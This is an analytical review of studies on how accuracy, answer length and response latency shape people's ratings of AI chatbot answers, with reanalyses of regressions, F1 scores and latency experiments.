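*Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) compared what caregivers said mattered in a chatbot's advice about children's infections with how they rated its answers. The researchers asked 191 American caregivers how important eight qualities were. More than 80% put accuracy and credibility in the top two of five levels of importance, a larger share than for any other quality. Each caregiver then rated six GPT-4o answers from 1 to 5 on the same qualities and on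 overall satisfaction. The answers came in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic.

An ordinal regression, which predicts the odds of a higher satisfaction level, gave these odds ratios for one extra point on each quality:

| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
| Thoroughness (depth) | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
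| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

The regression is weak evidence that caregivers value accuracy less than they claim. The estimated effects of usefulness and accuracy differ by only about 1.8 standard errors, even before allowing for the overlap between the two qualities. That overlap is probably large, because wrong advice about a sick child is not useful. Because the regression compares answers of equal usefulness, its estimate for accuracy leaves out the harm that inaccuracy does by making an answer less useful. The ranking of the qualities also depends on how the researchers divided them up. One more point on both accuracy and credibility multiplies the odds by 1.81 × 1.52 = 2.75, which is more than one more point on usefulness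 does.

Caregivers also rated how accurate the answers seemed. The researchers had left out qualities that need medical expertise to judge, and they did not plant any errors. Caregivers agreed most on perceived accuracy, and ratings were high on all eight qualities. If every answer seems about equally accurate, a parent can care most about accuracy and still give ratings that depend mainly on other things. The importance caregivers say they place on accuracy can therefore differ from its regression weight in this study without either being wrong.

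### Do raters notice errors?

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. The programmers in their study mostly agreed with Copilot's verdicts on a medical records system, although those verdicts matched the experts' poorly. The gap between agreement and accuracy was wider for the places in the code that Copilot cited, which received an average agreement rating of 3.34 out of 4 but an F1 score of only 0.203.

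One requirement was that the system have procedures for creating passwords. The assistant cited a file that handles resetting them, and the participant strongly agreed. The file is real and concerns passwords, so someone has to understand the code to see that it doesn't show whether the system meets the requirement.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The verdicts have four levels, from "satisfied" to "denied", and F1 counts a verdict one level away from the experts' as just as wrong as the opposite one. A programmer could reasonably agree with "satisfied" where the experts chose "weakly satisfied". The published F1 for code locations, 0.203, also contains a mistake. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited locations that are right) and recall (the share of right locations that the assistant cited), so it can't be higher than their ordinary average, which is (0.151 + 0.142)/2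 = 0.147. Correcting this would make the assistant look worse. The reported averages also don't show whether programmers agreed less with wrong verdicts than with right ones, which would be the clearest test of whether they noticed errors.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports results separately for correct and incorrect chatbot answers. Participants answered questions with help from a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when its answer was right and worse when it was wrong. People who were more familiar with chatbots also did worse when it was wrong. How well a panel notices errors therefore depends on who is on it, and frequent users are not necessarily better at noticing them.

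Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked 50 random PRISM conversations, spending up to 30 minutes on each claim. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and 9 of these contained errors, most of them plausible. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes, while one with expert knowledge caught an invented fact. Nine responses are too few to estimate a rate. But if most conversations contain few checkable claims, accuracy can have little effect on the average rating, even if users penalize every error they notice.

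Raters may also use "correct" to mean something broader than factual accuracy. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) notes that people who scored chatbots on many criteria confused correctness with depth and consistency. In PRISM, participants perceived longer answers as more factual. Both results make a high accuracy score from a lay rater hard to interpret, though neither shows that the longer answers were wrong.

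### Why accuracy leads in QoNext and length leads here

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, and the study designs explain the apparent conflict without any assumption about what people want. Each kind of study left out the other's main feature. Guo and colleagues kept length roughly constant and did not vary formatting, so neither could explain much of the variation in QoNext. Compar:IA, *RSI Arena* and the PRISM reanalysis did not measure whether answers were correct, so they could not estimate the effect of accuracy.

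Leaving accuracy out of a regression can also inflate the weight on length. Suppose correct answers score 20 points higher than wrong ones on PRISM's scale, and an answer one standard deviation longer is 5 percentage points more likely to be correct. Omitting accuracy would then add 20 × 0.05 = 1 point to the weight on length. For accuracy to explain all 5.56 points, the longer answer would have to be 28 percentage points more likely to be correct, which seems too much for ordinary chat. Nobody has measured the actual difference in these data.

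Even a perfect measure of accuracy would probably explain less of the variation in ordinary answers than in QoNext. Let a share $p$ of the answers be wrong, let raters notice an error with probability $d$, and let a noticed error cost $\delta$ points. The variance in ratings due to accuracy is then

$$p(1-p)\,(d\,\delta)^2.$$

If half the answers are wrong, raters notice every error, and each noticed error lowers the rating by 2.3 points on a five-point scale, the variance in ratings due to accuracy is 1.32. If one answer in ten is wrong and raters notice 30% of the errors, the variance is 0.04, about thirty times less, even though a noticed error still lowers the rating by 2.3 points. A subtle mistake may also lower the rating less than an absurd one, which would reduce the variance further.

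Some parts of this calculation have better evidence than others. In QoNext, half the answers are inaccurate by design, and most of the published examples are absurd. The programmers' high agreement with poor verdicts and the effect of trust in *The Decision to Verify* suggest that people miss many plausible errors. But none of these studies had the same people rate both absurd and subtle errors, so the effect of an error's size on ratings remains a reasonable guess.

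Length may also predict votes because longer answers are more complete. Extra words are more likely to supply something the person needed when an answer is short, and length matters most among short answers on Compar:IA. In PRISM, length matters more for longer prompts and in conversations about controversial topics, which often call for more explanation. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, the lowest-rated assistant had a median answer of 61 tokens. After its agent retrained it on the votes, the median was 508 tokens, and its gap to a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. These gaps are adjusted for length and formatting, so longer answers were probably not the only improvement. Another assistant gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

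Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, changed the length of answers experimentally. Practising attorneys first compared pieces of legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at different levels of quality. They preferred the better piece in 70.3% of 300 comparisons, but it was nearly always the longer one. The researchers then had the model lengthen the weaker piece to reverse the difference in length. For example, a 600-word piece paired with a 1,000-word one was expanded to about 1,400 words. When the same attorneys judged the new pairs, they preferred the better piece in only 43.7% of comparisons.

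If the rewrite reversed the effect of length and changed nothing else, the two results give

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L, \qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L,$$

where $L$ is the part of the lead that goes with length and $Q$ is the rest. The solution is $L = 13.3$ and $Q = 7.0$ percentage points, so about two thirds of the original lead goes with length. With only 12 attorneys, the 95% interval for that share runs from 43% to 94%.

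This is the best evidence that making an answer longer can win votes, even from experts. The attorneys may have preferred the longer answers for their extra analysis, though, because a model that has to write 1,400 words instead of 600 will usually add analysis as well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Testing whether length alone wins votes would require a third version that gives the short answer's analysis in more words.

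The caregivers' comments also suggest that people want particular information rather than length. Their most common complaint, in 120 of 415 negative comments, was that an answer was too long or slow to get to the point. Almost as many, 116, wanted more detail. Huang, Cecil and colleagues read those comments and found that the missing detail was often specific, such as when to see a doctor or where a claim came from. A short answer can include both, but a predictor that uses only word count would score it below a longer answer that leaves them out.

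## How latency affects ratings

Longer answers take longer to appear, so in ordinary chats the weight on length also reflects how people react to waiting. Three studies of waiting itself got different results. In QoNext, slow delivery lowered ratings. In an experiment with writing and advice tasks, people who waited longer for the first word found the answers more thoughtful. Among users of a diary chatbot, ratings hardly changed with the delay. The results differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of waiting.

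### Four measures of waiting

For an answer of $n$ tokens, the total time from sending the prompt to seeing the last word is

$$T = t_1 + n\,v + d.$$

Here $t_1$ is the time to first token, $v$ is the output speed in seconds per token, and $d$ is the length of any pause after the text starts. A pause before the first word counts toward $t_1$. Two assistants can take the same total time and still feel different, for example if one shows a blank screen for 20 seconds and then the whole answer, while the other starts at once and takes 20 seconds to finish.

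*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports real delays measured with software that puts chatbots into online surveys. With streaming, which displays text as the model produces it, the first characters appeared after a median of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds, depending on the model and set-up. In the slowest 5% of cases, the first characters took at least 0.7 to 20 seconds to appear, and the complete reply took at least 36 to 53 seconds.

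The QoNext settings give these times for a 400-token answer:

| Output speed | Time for the text alone | Total with a 3-second pause | Total with a 7-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds per token | 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 0.05 seconds per token | 20 seconds | 23 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 0.1 seconds per token | 40 seconds | 43 seconds | 47 seconds |

Across the grid, speed changes the total wait by 36 seconds and pause length changes it by only 4, so speed accounts for about 99% of the variance in total time. Even if people disliked every second of waiting equally, speed would explain about 81 times as much of the variation in ratings as pause length. The larger loss from removing speed in the ablation is therefore not evidence that people mind slow text more than a pause.

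Raters may mind a second added by slow text less than a second of pause. If the features' effects are additive and the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.07 points, the drop in the predictor's correlations without speed implies that the slowest text scores 0.4 to 0.7 points below the fastest, or 0.01 to 0.02 points per second. The same calculation for pause length gives 0.04 to 0.07 points per second. The drop without pause length is too small to distinguish from zero, so this estimate doesn't show that pauses are worse, but it does show that the ranking of the two features is a poor guide to the effect of a second of each.

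A pause's position is measured as a share of the answer, so when the pause starts also depends on how fast the text appears. A pause three quarters of the way through starts after 3 seconds of fast text but after 30 seconds of slow text. A predictor that treats position as a feature separate from speed gives both pauses the same value.

Many of these pauses may not make readers wait. Adults read silently at roughly four words a second, so 400 tokens, or about 300 words, take them about 75 seconds. Even the slowest QoNext text appears faster than that. When it pauses a quarter of the way through, a reader at this pace still has almost nine seconds of unread text, longer than the longest pause. Only a pause before the first word would make this reader wait. People who skim would run out of text sooner, and participants who had to rate fluidity probably watched for pauses.

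### How scores changed in QoNext

Guo and colleagues report that scores were high and close together at the fastest speed, varied most at the middle speed and fell sharply at the slowest. They describe three-second pauses as tolerable for most people. Scores were clearly lower with pauses of five and seven seconds, and the seven-second pause led to many more low ratings. The study had no pause-free answers for comparison, so "tolerable" means only that answers with three-second pauses scored higher than answers with longer ones.

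Guo and colleagues report that inaccurate answers got uniformly low scores. About half the answers at every speed were inaccurate, so overall scores at the fastest speed should fall into a high group and a low group, but the paper describes them as clustering near the top. That description would better fit ratings of responsiveness, which correlated only moderately with the overall ratings. The ablation does support the claim that slow text lowers overall ratings, but the effect is probably smaller than "sharp decline" suggests.

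Pauses a quarter or three quarters of the way through an answer lowered ratings slightly more than pauses in the middle. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the weight people give the beginning and end of an experience. They don't say how pauses before the first word compared. The differences between positions may be noise, since the predictor did almost as well without pause position as a feature.

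Guo and colleagues based their choice of speeds on old rules about computer response times, according to which people perceive a delay of under 0.1 seconds as instant and accept one of up to a second. Those rules concern the wait between an action and the computer's response, but Guo and colleagues applied them to the gap between tokens. Even their slowest setting, with a gap of 0.1 seconds, is at the threshold for "instant". If people disliked that setting, it was probably because 400 of those gaps add up to 40 seconds.

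### Waiting 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) varied only the time to first token. They randomly assigned 240 American adults to a constant delay of 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Everyone used GPT-4o for three tasks, with as many prompts as they liked. Half the groups did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan for a school collaboration platform. The others did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to quit marketing and become an artist.

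During the wait, participants saw a pulsing cursor and no message about what the assistant was doing. The text then appeared at 25 tokens per second. A 400-token answer would take 16 seconds to appear, so delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds would give total times of 18, 25 and 36 seconds. The longest total time would be only twice the shortest, despite the tenfold difference in the delay before the first word.

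The delays of two, nine and twenty seconds are based on the same kind of response-time guidance as the rules behind QoNext's speeds. According to that guidance, people keep their train of thought for about one second while waiting, and their attention for about ten. Two seconds is close to the first limit, nine is just under the second, and twenty is well past it.

Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities after completing all three tasks. The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20 seconds. The average usefulness rating was 6.19 with a 2-second delay and 6.44 with 9 seconds. The 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ significantly from either. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of trust, clarity, relevance, understanding of the task or whether the answers met expectations.

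The significant differences are about 0.3 standard deviations, and the evidence for them is moderate. With seven ratings, a strict correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007. In the overall tests, thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) is right at that threshold and usefulness (p = 0.028) misses it. The researchers also measured six kinds of workload, including frustration, and found no effect of latency on any of them.

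People wrote their own prompts, so the groups did not rate identical answers. Some participants reported putting more information into each prompt to avoid another wait, and 7 of the 12 who described changing their approach were in the 20-second group. Better prompts could have produced better answers. The number of prompts did not change with the delay, but their content may have. Tan and colleagues logged the conversations, so other people could rate the answers without knowing the delay. If those raters also found the answers from the slower groups more thoughtful, the wait would have changed the answers as well as the way people saw them.

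### Why people thought the assistant was slow

About 27% of the 2-second group noticed a delay, compared with 66% of the 9-second group and 82% of the 20-second group. Tan and colleagues asked these 140 people how it had affected them. Some gave more than one kind of response:

| Response | Share of those who noticed a delay |
|---|---|
| Little or no effect | 45% |
| The AI was thinking or processing | 31% |
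| Acceptable if the answer was good | 14% |
| Possible technical problem | 14% |
| Changed how they used the assistant | 9% |
| Frustrating or disruptive | 7% |
| Used the time, for example to plan the next prompt | 4% |

Participants who waited longer more often explained the delay as the assistant thinking, which fits their higher ratings for thoughtfulness. But they also expressed more frustration and more concerns about reliability. One participant in the 20-second group who was working on an advice task wondered whether the internet connection had failed. These comments do little to explain the 2-second group's lower ratings, because most of that group noticed no delay and so were never asked about it.

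### The 63 people whose delays overshot

The experiment could not fully control the delay. Before the analysis, Tan and colleagues removed 63 people, about a fifth of those otherwise eligible, because their median wait was more than 20% longer than planned. The rule allowed an extra 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group but 4 seconds in the 20-second group. A slow connection or busy server could easily add half a second, so the rule was much stricter for the 2-second group.

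The removals could have biased the comparison because they came after random assignment. If they fell mostly on the 2-second group, the people who remained in it may have had better connections, or used the assistant at quieter times, than people in the other groups. The final groups had 79, 80 and 81 members, but the removals may still have been uneven, since the researchers may have recruited more people for one group. The direction of any bias is also unclear. The researchers released their data, and if the files include the people they removed, comparing everyone by assigned delay would preserve the original randomisation.

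### Do slow answers win votes?

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that slower answers gained no detectable net advantage in votes across 324,029 conversations on the Compar:IA arena. If people took a wait as a sign of thought and valued it, slower answers should have won more votes. For repeated prompts, the site chose at random between streaming a fresh answer and instantly showing a stored one from the same model. When the first answer came slowly, fewer visitors went on to send a second prompt.

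The net result could hide two effects that cancel out, such as some voters rewarding apparent effort while others penalize the wait. Streaming also changes both the time to first token and the output speed, so the result does not isolate the effect of either. Still, it is a reason not to slow an assistant down on purpose. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might do this, but warn that an artificial delay can make people credit the assistant with reasoning that never took place.

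In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, participants did not send fewer prompts when delays were longer, probably because they had paid tasks to finish. Visitors to an arena, however, can leave. A developer who looks only at ratings or votes could therefore miss a drop in use caused by latency.

### Four months with a diary chatbot

*MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) studied 40 people who wrote about their daily lives to Luke, a diary companion built on GPT-4.1-mini, from November 2025 to February 2026. They rated each session from 1 to 7. The study was mainly a test of memory, and each session was randomly assigned one of seven memory set-ups, ranging from a short summary of earlier conversations to the entire history.

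To analyse satisfaction, the researchers excluded nine people whose ratings barely varied and two whose messages contained template or pasted AI text. That left 29 people and 1,270 sessions with valid data. The researchers standardised each person's ratings, as in QoNext.

None of three latency measures correlated significantly with session ratings. The rank correlation was −0.035 for a session's average total response time and −0.026 for time to first token. For the slowest response in a session it was −0.012, so there was no sign that a single long wait lowered the session's rating.

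Most delays were short, however. Luke usually replied in one or two sentences, and average total response times ranged from 1.93 seconds with the summary to 3.27 seconds with the full history. The 95th percentile was 6.5 seconds. One response took 34.3 seconds, but a few extreme waits can have little effect on a correlation across 1,270 sessions.

A correlation near zero over such a narrow range doesn't rule out a real dislike of waiting. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.035 is about −0.09 to 0.02. Suppose session averages of latency had a standard deviation of 0.7 seconds and each extra second lowered the rating by 0.1 standard deviations. The correlation would then be −0.07, which is inside that interval. Speed changed the wait by 36 seconds in QoNext, and over that range the same effect would lower ratings by 3.6 standard deviations if it stayed linear.

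Reply length could also have partly hidden any dislike of waiting. Longer replies take longer to finish, and users gave higher ratings to sessions with longer replies, which would raise the correlation between total time and satisfaction. Time to first token depends much less on reply length, so its correlation of −0.026 is better evidence that delays of a second or two hardly mattered.

Earlier research on search engines also found a weak link between delay and ratings. In 2007, Brutlag, Hutchinson and Stone had 40 people use two mock search engines for *User Preference and Search Engine Latency*. One engine took 0.25 seconds and the other took 2, 3, 4 or 5 seconds, depending on the participant. Participants were asked which engine they preferred after every ten searches, and in 280 of 480 cases they had no preference. When they could choose an engine at the end, those whose slower engine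 took five seconds had an estimated 81% chance of picking the fast one. As on Compar:IA, the delay affected what people did more clearly than how they judged the results.

### Why the results differ

The three main studies differ in several ways at once:

| | QoNext | Writing and advice tasks | Diary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of delay | Slow text | Wait for the first word | Normal operation |
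| Range | 7 to 47 seconds in total for 400 tokens | 2 to 20 seconds to the first word | Mostly a few seconds in total |
| Delays each person met | A wide mix | One fixed delay | Many similar ones |
| Questions about speed | After every answer | Once, after the tasks | None in the session rating |
| Ratings with longer waits | Lower overall | Higher for two qualities, otherwise unchanged | Almost unchanged |

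The studies also asked for different ratings. QoNext asked for an overall rating, while the closest question in Tan and colleagues' study was whether the answers' quality met expectations. Delay had no significant effect on responses to that question. Someone can think an answer more thoughtful after a 20-second wait without being more satisfied with the assistant. The real disagreement is therefore about overall ratings, which fell with delay in QoNext but stayed roughly the same in the other two studies.

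The narrow range of delays is enough to explain the difference for the diary chatbot, but not the result for 20-second waits. A more likely reason for that result is that participants had no faster version to compare. A QoNext participant, by contrast, might see one answer finish in 7 seconds and the next in 47, then have to rate the second answer's speed. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, 18% of the people with a 20-second delay reported no delay.

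The QoNext data could provide a small test of this explanation, because the first answer in each participant's first session had no earlier answer to compare with. If slow text lowered those ratings much less than later ones, comparison would be an important part of the effect. With just over 70 participants, the test could detect only a large difference. A new experiment could show half the raters a single speed and the other half a mixture of speeds.

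People may also interpret a pause differently depending on where it falls. They may assume the assistant is working on the answer if the pause comes before the first word, but suspect a technical fault if the text stops mid-sentence. QoNext included pauses of the same length in both places, so anyone with the dataset could compare them, although the comparison would not show how participants interpreted the pauses.

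The task probably also changes how latency affects ratings, but the evidence is limited. QoNext participants watched videos of answers they did not need. Tan and colleagues' participants used the answers in their own writing and could plan while they waited. Tan and colleagues found no significant difference between creative and advice tasks in how delay affected ratings. Neither kind of task was urgent, so the result may not apply to someone who needs a quick fact during a meeting.

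### When a straight line misses the effect

If a short wait suggests thought and a long one suggests a fault, ratings could rise with delay and then fall. A linear regression with one weight for latency cannot represent this. Take these invented ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Time to first token | Average rating | Prediction from a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.8 | 6.02 |
| 9 seconds | 6.4 | 6.03 |
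| 20 seconds | 5.9 | 6.04 |

The average rating was 0.6 points higher for a wait of 9 seconds than for a wait of 2 seconds, but the best-fitting line through the three averages rises by only 0.001 points per second and explains less than 0.1% of the variation between them. Removing latency from this predictor would make almost no difference, so a developer might wrongly conclude that people don't care about it. A rank correlation, such as the one Sumida and colleagues used, can also miss the effect because it measures how consistently ratings rise or fall as latency increases.

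One remedy is to add the square of the delay $t$ as another feature. For the invented ratings this gives

$$\text{predicted rating} = 5.50 + 0.166\,t - 0.0073\,t^2,$$

which matches all three averages (with three adjustable numbers, it had to) and peaks at about 11 seconds. The position of the peak comes from the shape of a parabola, since nobody in the example waited between 9 and 20 seconds. At 40 seconds the formula predicts about 0.5, which is below the bottom of the scale.

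Brutlag and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each delay, so they did not have to assume a shape for the relationship between delay and ratings. This method can capture a rise, a fall or a sudden threshold, but it cannot predict ratings for delays between the tested ones without a further assumption. Decision trees also allow different shapes. In QoNext, they ranked the conditions about as well as linear regression did, so the relationship probably did not curve strongly within the range of speeds tested.

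In the study by Tan and colleagues, ratings of thoughtfulness levelled off, and ratings of usefulness at 20 seconds were not distinguishable from those at 9. The study therefore does not establish that ratings rise and then fall, although it describes a "sweet spot" at about nine seconds. A straight line would still be misleading. Fitted to the three averages for thoughtfulness, it rises by 0.018 points per second and predicts 6.5 for a 40-second wait, although the averages had almost stopped rising by 9 seconds. Researchers would need to test more delays, including some below 2 seconds and several between 9 and 20, to find out where waiting starts to lower ratings.
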